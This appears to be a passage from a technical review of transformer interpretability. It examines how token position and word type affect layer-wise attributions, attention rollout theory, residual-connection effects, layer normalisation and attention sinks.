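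Two texts could have very different scores for individual words and still produce the same profile. The stability of the profiles is therefore not evidence that a text's content has little effect on the scores.

### What shuffling the words tests

The profiles keep their shape even when the story is shuffled, which preserves its vocabulary but removes its grammar and plot. This is informative because shuffling severely disrupts a ten-word window, since nearby word order matters most for prediction. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested this in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Rearranging words within a 20-token stretch clearly worsened its predictions only if the stretch was among the last 20 tokens, a range that contains almost all of a ten-word window.

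However, shuffling the input does not undo what the model learned from ordinary text. A trained model will still predict a noun or an adjective after "the", even if the nine words before it are in random order. A recency effect that comes from training could therefore survive shuffling.

One remedy is to alter the training text as well. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained a new model with GPT-2's design for each kind of altered context, so that they could measure how much useful information each alteration removes without confusing this with a model's reaction to unfamiliar input. Shuffling all the words in a 512-token stretch removed 41% of what the stretch contributed to predicting the next 256 tokens, and 84% for the 256 tokens after those. Nobody appears to have computed position profiles for models trained this way. If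 recency were much weaker in a model trained on shuffled text, recency would have to be partly learned.

A position preference can be learned and still hold across many texts, as it does in dense retrievers. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* traces the retrievers' preferences to their training data. It also cites earlier work on MS MARCO, a search dataset in which relevant passages cluster near the beginning of documents. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO strengthened the retrievers' position bias.

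A simpler control would use untrained copies of the same models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed this test for methods that score the parts of an input. Researchers replace a model's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in a single layer, and compare the new scores with the originals. If the scores hardly change, they cannot reflect what the model has learned.

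For position profiles, the random copies would have to process the same windows as the trained models. Their profiles would probably not be flat, since Chowdhury found that input influence is already U-shaped in untrained networks. An untrained model's logit may also barely change between the baseline and the real input, which would make the normalised scores unstable.

### Content words and function words

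Rahimi and colleagues also compared content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with function words (such as determiners, prepositions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs).

The first version of the paper averaged each word's scores over all ten positions. In many early and middle layers, content words scored above 0.1, while function words scored 0.1 or less. The gap narrowed with depth and closed in the last layer, where every word type must score 0.1 because each word's scores are 1 at position 10 and 0 at the other nine positions. In the lower layers, the average over all words must stay close to 0.1, so if content words score above it, other words must score below it.

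In the revised version, function words have more recency than content words, and content words have more primacy. The researchers checked these differences with a permutation test, which randomly reassigns the labels "content" and "function" and recalculates the difference, here 1,000 times. A real difference should be larger than almost all of those from random labels. To correct for the number of comparisons, the researchers also controlled the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among the differences that pass the test. Without a correction, testing one difference at each of the 108 layers across the four models with a 5% threshold would produce about five false alarms even if word type had no effect.

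The test makes chance an unlikely explanation for a difference but does not measure its size, and with thousands of words even a small difference can pass the test. Function words also come from a short list, and a few, such as "the" and "of", recur constantly. If the shuffling treats each occurrence as separate evidence, the result for function words may largely reflect those few words.

A plausible reason for the difference is that function words constrain their immediate neighbours, while content words carry information about the topic that stays useful for longer. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this by deleting words more than five tokens before the predicted one. Deleting the content words raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 65%, compared with 17% for deleting the same number of random words. Deleting the function words raised the loss by about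 15%, roughly as much as deleting random words. Beyond 20 tokens, only deleting content words had a sizeable effect. O'Connor and Andreas found a similar pattern in a transformer, where deleting everything except the nouns from more distant text removed less than 15% of the usable information.

These experiments removed words from the input, so they support the explanation for input influence. In higher layers, a function word's position may matter for another reason. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text from individual hidden states in OPT, Phi and Llama models. This was easiest at determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, and hardest at nouns and adjectives. So the slot importance of "the" near the end of a window may come partly from information about earlier words that the model has gathered there.

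The predicted word could also distort the comparison, because a content word often follows a function word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that when Llama-3-8B predicts a determiner, the determiner typically becomes its top candidate by about layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so only near layer 20. Khandelwal and colleagues found that predicting nouns and verbs also requires more distant context. Needing more distant context would tend to lower the share of a function word at position 10, so the predicted word probably does not explain why function words have more recency. Comparing only windows with the same type of predicted word would show whether it does.

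### A stable average of unequal words

Profiles can differ between word types and still be stable across texts, because most texts contain the types in similar proportions. Khandelwal and colleagues note that texts usually contain slightly more content words than function words. The invented scores below illustrate this.

| | Positions 1 and 2 | Positions 3 to 8 | Positions 9 and 10 | Total | Primacy fraction | Recency fraction |
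|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Function words | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Equal mix | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

If a text contained 60% content words instead of 50%, its primacy fraction would rise from 0.18 to about 0.185 and its recency fraction would fall from 0.40 to 0.39. The profiles of the two texts would correlate almost perfectly, even though profiles differ considerably between word types. The shuffled story has exactly the same mix of word types as the original.

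In the table, function words have a higher recency fraction than content words but a lower score at the last two positions (0.38 compared with 0.42). Their fraction is higher because they score so low at the other positions. A higher recency fraction therefore does not necessarily mean that function words matter more than content words at the end of the window.

### How long the difference between word types lasts

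The revised paper is not entirely consistent about which layers show a difference between word types. According to its main text, content words have more primacy throughout the network, but according to its summary of the 50-word analysis, only the early layers are sensitive to word type. These statements are compatible if they refer to different quantities, since two word types can have the same average score at a layer and still differ in how that score is spread over positions. If both statements refer to the difference in primacy, part of the result does not replicate in the longer windows. In either case, the difference in primacy must disappear at the last layer, where the primacy fraction is zero for all words.

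*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, another study led by Maryam Rahimi, measured how much the average scores varied between parts of speech in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-2, and found a less regular pattern. In GPT-2, the variation peaked early and then declined almost steadily. In Phi-2 and Llama-2, it rose again in the middle-to-late layers, and in layers 18 to 26 of Llama-2 it came close to its early level. Sensitivity to word type is therefore not always limited to early layers.

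The same study computed conductance for the output of each layer's feed-forward network and described this as the position study's procedure. Such scores leave out what the residual connection carries past the feed-forward network. If the position profiles leave this out too, their raw totals need not equal the change in the logit at every layer, and the primacy fraction could rise from one layer to the next without any negative contributions. That would be another possible cause of GPT-Neo's early oscillation.

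Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, provide independent evidence that word types become more alike near the top of a network. They estimated how many independent variables are needed to describe the hidden states of each part of speech. In all four of their models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, these estimates differed mainly in the early and middle layers and converged in the last ones. For the two decoder-only models, they suggest that the last layer encodes the upcoming token instead of the current one. This fits the fading difference in the scores, but it concerns what the hidden states contain, not how much the prediction depends on them.

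After convergence, the prediction may still depend on which words the model has read, since their information may already have moved to later positions.

### The layer with the highest score for each word

The first version of the paper also identified each word's dominant layer, the layer where its normalised score is highest. Early layers were dominant most often at every position. Later layers were dominant for only a few words, though more often near the end of the window. When averaged over positions, early layers tended to be dominant for content words, while later layers were dominant more often for function words. This contrast was clear in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2 but weaker in Llama-3-8B.

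The result for function words may be weak evidence about what later layers do. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* points out that the last layer becomes dominant for words with low scores in earlier layers. The following invented scores, averaged over positions in a four-layer model, show why.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Dominant layer |
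|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content word | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Function word | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 4 |

The last layer gives both words the same score of 0.1, and it dominates the function word only because the other layers score that word lower. The below-average scores of function words therefore also explain why late layers dominate them.

Choosing the highest of 12 or 32 scores also favours layers whose scores vary widely, for instance because negative scores make some window totals very small. Such a layer can be dominant for many words even if its average is modest. This could explain why early layers are often dominant even at position 10, although the average importance there rises with depth.

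The distributions of dominant layers are also less stable across texts than the profiles, correlating at above 0.8 compared with above 0.99. Some drop is expected, because averaging over hundreds of words removes differences that remain when a dominant layer is chosen for each word.

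## How much influence input tokens have on the output, by position

The profiles in the previous sections show which hidden states a prediction depends on at each layer. Researchers have also studied the influence of the input tokens themselves, asking what profile a transformer's design would produce and whether trained models have it. A theory of attention alone predicts that the first token ends up with all the influence. Adding residual connections to the theory leaves the last token with a share too, and brings the predictions much closer to the measurements.

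### Attention rollout

In its general form, attention rollout lets the balance between the residual connection and attention differ from layer to layer. Layer $t$ keeps a share $1-\lambda_t$ of each hidden state and takes the remaining share $\lambda_t$ from attention:

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}, \qquad P = R^{(T)} R^{(T-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

As before, $A^{(t)}$ is the attention matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix. The last row of $P$ is the position profile, which gives the influence of each input position on the next-token prediction. Its entries add up to 1.

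The product is easier to understand as a random walk from the output back to the input. The walk starts at the last position above the top layer. At each layer on the way down, it stays where it is with probability $1-\lambda_t$ and otherwise jumps to a position chosen according to the attention weights. The influence of a token is the probability that the walk ends at that token's position. Because the causal mask forbids jumps to later positions, a walk with more jumps tends to end nearer the beginning of the sequence.

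The main disagreement is about $\lambda_t$. Abnar and Zuidema set it to 1/2. Wu and colleagues in effect set it to 1, which removes the residual connections, and Herasimchyk and colleagues measure it separately for each layer of a trained model.

### Collapse onto the first token without residual connections

Wu and colleagues make two assumptions in their proof that, without residual connections, the first token's influence on every position approaches 1 as layers are added:

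- The query and key matrices stay below some fixed size at every layer.
- The product of the value matrices stays below some fixed size, however many layers it covers.

The assumptions keep the raw attention scores within a fixed range. The softmax therefore gives every permitted position a weight of at least some $\varepsilon > 0$, and this minimum does not shrink with depth.

The rest of the proof is short. Consider all the tokens from position $j$ onwards. The $j-1$ positions before $j$ contain none of these tokens, because the mask prevents later information from reaching them. In each layer, every other position takes a share of at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$ from those earlier positions. The combined influence of the tokens from $j$ onwards therefore shrinks by at least that proportion per layer, which gives

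$$P_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^{t} \quad \text{for } 1 < j \le i$$

where $C$ is a constant and $t$ counts the layers. With $j = 2$, the argument covers every token except the first.

Influence can quickly collapse onto the first token. If attention is spread evenly over ten tokens, the first token has 10% of the influence on the last position after one layer, 29% after two, 51% after three and 99% after ten. GPT-2 has twelve layers, so on this theory its output should depend almost entirely on the first token. Real models don't behave this way, and Wu and colleagues left the mismatch as an open problem.

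Influence concentrates on the first token because every position can reach it, directly or indirectly. If the mask instead lets the first $K$ tokens attend to one another and all later tokens attend to them, influence concentrates on those $K$ tokens, and each keeps a share that does not vanish.

Position encodings that favour nearby tokens slow the drift of influence toward earlier tokens but don't reverse it. With ALiBi and a slope of $m$, the weight of a jump is multiplied by $e^{-m}$ for each position it crosses. If the content of the tokens makes no difference, the average jump is about $1/(e^m-1)$ positions long, or 0.8 positions for a slope of 0.8. The most influential token is then about 8 positions back after ten layers and 16 after twenty. Wu and colleagues derive this peak from a theorem that fixes the influences only up to constant factors, so the trend is more reliable than the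 exact position. They find the same trade-off for RoPE, but with a much weaker preference for nearby tokens, because RoPE rotates the slowest pairs of numbers by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

### Experiments with small attention-only networks

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks made only of single-head attention layers and a classifier. Each network received a list of eight labeled items and had to give the label of a query item. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list. In the tests, they put the same item at two positions and varied which of the two had the correct label, so that a difference in accuracy could come only from position.

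Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly, whether they used no position encoding, an ALiBi-style penalty or RoPE. This held over five training runs with 10,000 test sequences per condition. The ALiBi-style penalty weakened the preference more than RoPE did, as the theory predicts. These results support the theory in networks that have no residual connections, as it assumes, but they measure accuracy rather than influence.

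In a further experiment, the matching item was at either the first or the last position during training. Two-layer networks with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour only the first position. With RoPE or a sinusoidal encoding, they learned to favour both ends and were least accurate in the middle, which produced a U-shaped accuracy curve. The dip in the middle did not appear when the training data favoured only one position or none.

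### An exact profile for even attention

Chowdhury gives a formula for how much influence each input position has on the output when attention is spread evenly over all permitted positions. The formula applies to long inputs, in which a token's position can be written as a fraction $x$ between 0 (the beginning) and 1 (the end).

With one layer and no residual connection, the walk jumps from the end of the input to a random point, and every point is equally likely. The density of influence is therefore $\rho_1(x) = 1$. From a point $z$, the next jump lands anywhere between 0 and $z$ with density $1/z$. To reach $x$ in two jumps, the walk must first land at some $z$ between $x$ and 1, so

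$$\rho_2(x) = \int_x^1 \frac{1}{z}\,dz = \ln\frac{1}{x}$$

Each further layer adds another jump. Substituting $u = \ln(1/z)$ turns the integral into one over a power of $u$:

$$\rho_{H+1}(x) = \int_x^1 \rho_H(z)\,\frac{1}{z}\,dz = \int_0^{\ln(1/x)} \frac{u^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}\,du = \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H}}{H!}$$

For $H$ layers the density is thus

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

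Integrating from 0 to $c$ gives the share of the first part of the input:

$$\int_0^c \rho_H(x)\,dx = c\sum_{r=0}^{H-1}\frac{(\ln 1/c)^r}{r!}$$

For the first 20% of positions, $c = 0.2$ and $\ln 5 = 1.609$. Two layers give $0.2 \times (1 + 1.609) = 0.52$, and a third adds $0.2 \times 1.609^2/2 = 0.26$.

| Layers | First 20% of positions | Middle 60% | Last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
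| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.002 |

These are primacy and recency fractions for input influence. One layer of even attention spreads influence equally across positions, and three layers give the first fifth of the input more than three quarters of the influence. For ten tokens, exact calculation gives primacy fractions of 0.20, 0.49 and 0.72 for one, two and three layers, so the formula is a fair approximation even for a window that short.

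### Residual connections and the spike at the last token

Even attention without residual connections produces no recency at all, since the density falls all the way from the beginning to the end. Chowdhury then lets each layer take a share $\alpha$ from attention and keep the rest. The number of jumps now varies. The walk makes no jumps with probability $(1-\alpha)^H$, in which case it ends at the last token. Otherwise it makes some number of jumps $r$ and follows the density for $r$ layers:

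$$(1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\rho_r(x)$$

The symbol $\delta(1-x)$ stands for a spike at the last token, where a finite share of the influence is concentrated at a single point. The table shows the shares for 24 layers, the depth of the model in Chowdhury's main tests.

| Share taken from attention in each layer | Spike at the last token | First 20% | Middle 60% | Last 20%, including the spike |
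|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 50% | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The amount of mixing matters more than whether residual connections exist. With 4% mixing, the profile is U-shaped and the last fifth of the input has the most influence. With 50% mixing, the value in Abnar and Zuidema's rollout, almost all the influence is at the beginning, even though the network has residual connections.

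Chowdhury calls the middle of the input a "factorial dead zone" because the formula for the density divides by $(H-1)!$. This description is accurate for a model without residual connections, where the density at the midpoint after 24 layers would be about $8 \times 10^{-27}$, compared with 1 for an even spread. With residual connections, most of the middle's influence comes from walks with few jumps, for which the factorial is small. The density at the midpoint is about 0.0001 if attention supplies 50% of each new hidden state, and about 0.5 if it supplies 4%.

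### Untrained and trained Qwen2-0.5B

Chowdhury compared the theory with Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The study measured each token's influence as the norm of the gradient of the output with respect to that token's embedding. It used the sum of all the logits as the output to avoid a separate calculation for every token in the vocabulary.

With random weights, the influence of the model's input tokens peaked at the beginning, was low in the middle and spiked sharply at the last token. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02. The rank correlation is weak evidence for the formula, because any curve that falls steadily until the last token would have about as high a correlation. The small distance is better evidence. GPT-2 small and medium also had U-shaped profiles before training.

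Removing RoPE from the untrained model made almost no difference. Untrained queries and keys point in random directions, and rotating a random vector gives another random vector, so attention remains even on average. The recency peak of an untrained model can therefore arise without a position encoding that favours nearby tokens.

To see what training changes, Chowdhury averaged the gradients of the fully trained model over 200 texts from a question-answering dataset. The U shape remained, but the recency peak widened from a single token to the last 10–15% of the input. Sharp local spikes also appeared. When the inputs were made of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes fell on the boundaries between excerpts, so a token's influence in the trained model depends on changes in content as well as on position.

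The ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 afterwards. Chowdhury takes this as a sign that training cannot overcome the low influence that the architecture gives to middle positions. But training also lowered their relative influence further, so the untrained profile does not fully account for the trained one. In a separate run, the influence of the middle positions fell relative to that of the last token within the first 100 training steps, but this is too few steps to show what full training could achieve.

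Chowdhury also argues that middle positions learn more slowly because they receive smaller gradients. This is less convincing because a transformer uses the same attention parameters at every position. In ordinary training, the model also predicts the next token at every position, so each middle token is the most recent token for one of those predictions.

The sum of all logits is a questionable measure for a trained model, because a token that raises every logit equally would score highly without changing the model's predictions. This matters less in an untrained model, because the theory predicts the same profile for any combination of logits.

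### Three forces and the condition for collapse

Herasimchyk and colleagues assume that later positions never give an early stretch of the input more total weight than earlier positions do. Under this condition, they prove that the causal mask moves influence towards the beginning with each added layer, and that stronger residual connections (smaller values of $\lambda_t$) and a position encoding that favours recent tokens move it towards the end.

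Each result holds for every possible early stretch, not just the first 20%. The condition is also realistic for average attention patterns. The researchers checked combinations of two positions and an early stretch in their models, and found only tiny violations, in at most one in a million combinations for ALiBi models and 0.42% for RoPE models.

The collapse theorem also extends to networks with residual connections. If the total amount of mixing, $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots$, grows without limit as layers are added, all the influence still collapses onto the first token. If the sum stays finite, every position keeps some influence from its own token. The proof again requires limits on the query, key and value matrices, and on the size of any positional bias.

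For example, if every layer takes 4% from attention, the total grows without limit as layers are added, so a deep enough network would collapse. If the share in layer $t$ were $1/t^2$, the total would never exceed 1.65, and the last token would keep some of its influence at any depth. Depth alone therefore doesn't reliably predict collapse. Real models have a fixed number of layers, so their total is always finite and we can't use the theorem to tell whether they collapse. In Chowdhury's network with 24 layers and a share of 4%, the total is 0.96, and the last token's spike is close to $e^{-0.96} = 0.38$.

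### Measuring how much attention contributes

To apply the theory to a trained model, Herasimchyk and colleagues need a value of $\lambda_t$ for each layer. They calculate it from the size of the hidden states before and after attention:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{new}}\rVert + \lVert \text{attention output}\rVert - \lVert X_{\text{old}}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X_{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

The formula accounts for direction as well as length. Suppose the old hidden state has length 10 and the attention output has length 2. If they point the same way, the new hidden state has length 12 and attention's share is 0.17. If they are at right angles, the share is 0.11, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 0. A simple ratio of lengths, $2/(2+10)$, would give 0.17 in all three cases.

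This measurement choice has a large effect on the theory's accuracy, and the theory does not determine which formula to use. Across ten models given the same texts, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.10 with the directional formula and 0.24 with the simple ratio. The directional formula was better for all five RoPE models, but the simple ratio was better for three of the five ALiBi models.

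Chowdhury fairly objects that a profile calculated from trained models cannot show what the architecture does before training. Herasimchyk and colleagues remove the effects of content from attention in ALiBi models, leaving only the mask and the fixed distance penalties, but they still take $\lambda_t$ from the trained network. For RoPE models, they also use average attention contributions from real text, because removing the content would remove the position signal too. Their results are therefore better evidence of how influence spreads through trained models than of where the pattern comes from.

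### Predicted and measured influence in 30 settings

The main test covers ten models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three text collections, for 30 settings in total. For each 256-token input, Herasimchyk and colleagues used the length of the gradient to measure how sensitive the predicted token's probability was to small changes in each embedding. They averaged these lengths over many inputs and compared the resulting profile with three rollouts.

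| Share taken from attention | Mean Wasserstein distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| 100%, with no residual connections | 0.62 |
| 50% in every layer | 0.60 |
| Measured separately for each layer | 0.09 |

The rollout with measured shares was closest in all 30 settings. Its distance ranged from 0.02 in the best settings to 0.19 for MPT-7B on one collection. It was also closest for all ten models with inputs of 2,048 tokens, although the 50% rollout nearly matched it for two of the ALiBi models, MPT-7B and BLOOM-7B1.

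However, the two other rollouts are easy to beat because they put most of the influence near the first token. If a prediction puts all of it there, its Wasserstein distance equals the average position of the measured influence, on a scale from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last. A distance of 0.62 suggests that measured influence lies, on average, a little past the middle of the input. A flat profile has an average position of 0.5, so its mean distance could be as low as about 0.12. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not report this comparison. Without it, the improvement from 0.62 to 0.09 shows that real models do not collapse, but it is weaker evidence of how well the theory predicts the details of the profile.

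Input attributions from seven models support the U shape. Proietti and colleagues generally found peaks at both ends of the input when models predicted the next word, except in Llama-3.2-1B, which showed the unstable oscillation described earlier.

### Blanking out tokens and rescaling attention

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which may differ from the effect of removing a token altogether. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore repeated the test by setting one token's embedding at a time to zero and recording how far the predicted token's logit moved in either direction. On one text collection, the mean distance from this measure was 0.10 for the rollout with measured shares, against 0.64 and 0.63 for the others. The agreement is therefore not specific to gradients, though the distance for Qwen2.5-72B was higher, at 0.20.

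The researchers also tested whether the theory could predict the effect of changing a model. In six models, they multiplied the attention output of every layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and left the residual connections alone. The theory predicts that weaker attention moves influence from the first tokens to the last, and that stronger attention does the opposite. They compared the first and last 26 positions, which gave 24 predictions. All 24 changes were in the predicted direction, but four were too small to distinguish from zero.

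The predicted sizes were much less accurate. With attention at 0.8 of its usual strength, the share of the last 26 tokens should have risen by 8.9 percentage points in MPT-7B and 9.6 points in SmolLM3, but it rose by only 1.6 and 0.9 points. The researchers suggest that the rest of the network partly compensates, because changing one layer's output also changes the attention patterns in later layers, which the theory holds fixed. The experiment is good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual path affects the profile, but it also suggests that rollout is unreliable for predicting how much an intervention will change it.

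### Networks without a U-shaped profile

Huan and Yuan use simple counterexamples to show that a causal mask and residual connections do not guarantee a U shape. They measure influence as the squared gradient of the loss.

If a transformer's value matrices are all zero, attention passes no information between positions, even with the causal mask in place. Early tokens then have no extra influence, provided the loss weights the predictions at all positions equally. With the same kind of loss, every token also has equal influence in a network made only of residual connections, so there is no recency effect either.

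Their explanation is that residual connections preserve a preference for recent tokens but do not create it. When researchers study only the prediction at the last position, the gradient starts there, and the residual path carries it directly to the last input token. When they average over predictions at all positions, the gradient starts evenly spread across positions. The recency peak in the rollouts therefore depends partly on studying a single prediction.

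Contributions can also cancel out. Suppose the residual path contributes 1, 0.5 and 1 to the gradients at the beginning, middle and end, and attention contributes −1, 0.5 and −1. Both sets of contributions are larger in magnitude at the ends than in the middle. Their sums are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle token has any influence. Rollout cannot represent this case because all its weights are positive.

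Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample in which influence is not U-shaped, even with positive weights. In a network with three positions, the last attends almost entirely to the second, and the second attends almost entirely to itself. With a total mixing of 2 spread over many small steps, the three tokens have influences of 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. The middle token has the most influence even though the network meets their condition on attention patterns and the three forces all act as described. A U shape requires enough attention to the beginning and little enough mixing for the last token to keep its share of the influence.

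### Layer normalisation and recent positions

Layer normalisation, the rescaling of hidden states before attention, can also make attention favour recent positions. None of the rollouts includes it as a separate factor. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the effect in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, using a network with no learned weights or position encoding. Its layers use the normalised hidden states directly as queries, keys and values.

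The effect comes from averaging. In the first layer, each position mixes its own random vector with those of all earlier positions. A later position mixes more vectors, which partly cancel, so the result is shorter. It also shares more of its vectors with the position that is looking back at it. Without normalisation these two effects cancel exactly on average, and in the second layer every earlier position gets the same attention score. Normalisation removes the difference in length, which leaves later positions with the higher scores. For vectors of $d$ numbers, the score that any position gives to an earlier position $j$ is proportional to

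$$\frac{E + j - 1}{\sqrt{E^2 + j - 1}}, \qquad E = e^{\sqrt d}$$

With $d = 16$, position 9 scores 14% higher than position 1. With $d = 64$, the difference is only 0.3%, because each position attends almost entirely to itself in the first layer.

Kim and colleagues simulated this network ten million times with ten random vectors. They measured the fraction of times that the nearer of two earlier positions had the higher score in the second layer. A fraction of 0.5 means no preference for either position.

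| Network | 16 numbers per vector | 64 numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| With normalisation | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| With normalisation and similar input vectors | 0.638 | 0.554 |
| The same, with residual connections | 0.593 | 0.546 |

The preference is clear only when the input vectors share a common component, as trained models' embeddings usually do. Residual connections weaken it slightly because they add back each position's own vector, which the other positions share less.

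These figures describe raw attention scores in a single layer, not how much the input tokens influence the output. As with ALiBi, each layer can favour nearby positions while the influence of early tokens still builds up over many layers. The simulations also don't contradict Chowdhury's finding of even attention in untrained models. Those models multiply the hidden states by separate random matrices to get queries and keys, so similar hidden states don't automatically have high attention scores. It remains unclear whether the effect is important in a trained model, since Kim and colleagues left out learned weights, feed-forward layers and RoPE.

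### Recency in sliding-window models

Sliding-window layers, such as GPT-Neo's local layers, limit attention to a fixed number of recent positions. Wu and colleagues prove that in a network of such layers without residual connections, influence still concentrates on the first token as layers are added, but more slowly than with full attention. With a window of $w$ positions and an input of $N$ tokens, it takes at least $(N-1)/(w-1)$ layers for information to travel from the first position to the last. For 2,048 tokens and a window of 256, that means nine layers.

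A token can be within reach of the last position and still have little influence on it. In a model with 16 layers and this window, where each layer takes 4% from attention and spreads it evenly over the window, the longest possible walk covers 4,080 positions, twice the length of the input. But the average walk makes only 0.64 jumps of 127.5 positions, so it ends about 82 positions before the last token. Getting back more than 765 positions takes at least four jumps, and only 0.3% of walks make that many.

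With full attention in all 16 layers and the same 4% share, the first 20% of the 2,048 tokens would have about 15% of the influence. With sliding windows, they have less than two millionths of it. The recency effect therefore builds up through the layers, as each one adds a little information from nearby tokens and almost none from distant ones. Giving one of the 16 layers full attention would raise the share of the first 20% to nearly 1%, because that layer can attend directly to any earlier token.

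## Attention to the first token and its effect on the prediction

In many trained models, most attention heads give the first token a large share of their attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Attention rollout treats attention weights as a measure of influence, so a sink can make the first token look more important than it is. Rahimi and colleagues link sinks to the early bump in their profiles.

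### Attention weight and contribution

A head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. A token with a high weight therefore contributes little if its value vector is short. Suppose a head at position 10 has the weights below, and all the value vectors point in the same direction, so that their lengths add up.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution | Contribution if the head could not attend to the first token |
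|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | – |
| "harbour" | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| All others | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.48 | 2.00 |

The first token gets 80% of the attention but supplies only 17% of the head's output. Removing it would raise the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25 after the softmax, making the output more than four times as large. The first token's main role is therefore to keep the head's output small.

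Layer conductance includes both effects. If this head's output raises the logit, the first position could have a negative score, because its key draws attention away from the other tokens.

Trained models have short value vectors at the sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that from about the second layer of Llama-3-8B onward, the first token has a much longer hidden state than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. It still attracts attention because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which more than offsets the key's short length.

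### The discovery of attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the phenomenon while trying to run language models on endless text. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent keys and values limits memory use, but this failed as soon as the model discarded those of the first few tokens.

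On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model's predictions depended on having tokens at those positions, but much less on which tokens they were.

Their explanation starts from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the weight must go somewhere, and the initial tokens are convenient because every later position can attend to them. Discarding them removes most of the softmax's denominator and inflates all the other weights, as in the last column of the example.

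Several initial tokens can share this role. In Llama-2-7B, keeping one initial token reduced perplexity from 3,360 to 11.88, and keeping four reduced it to 9.59. Xiao and colleagues suspected that several tokens shared the role because the training sequences began with arbitrary tokens. When they trained a small model with the same learned token at the start of every sequence, keeping that token alone was enough.

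Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that researchers had already described a similar pattern, "null attention", in 2019, and that Brunner and colleagues observed a related effect in BERT the same year.

### Sinks from layer to layer

In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues found that the first two layers attend mainly to nearby tokens, while heads in every later layer attend heavily to the first token. These later layers closely match those in which a few tokens have massive activations, the extremely large values described earlier. Sun and colleagues identified where these values appear and disappear.

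| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear in | Massive activations disappear in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 4 and 5 | Layers 27 and 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Layer 7 | Layer 40 |

Attention to the first token varies in strength across this range. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model, with fewer in the middle layers.

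Gu and colleagues found sinks in 99% of Llama-3-8B's heads and 77% of GPT-2 XL's, using a threshold of 30% and inputs of 64 tokens. These figures do not apply to ten-word windows. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, warn that short inputs inflate such counts, because early positions have few tokens to attend to. If every position spreads its attention evenly, the first token receives an average of 7% of the attention with 64 tokens but 29% with ten, just below the 30% threshold.

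### How sinks form

Unlike every other position, the first can attend only to itself. Kiya and colleagues tested whether this is enough to create a sink by forcing position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 0.1% to 74%. It also rose in the other four models, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Giving the first token's key a different RoPE position had little effect on the sink in most of the models.

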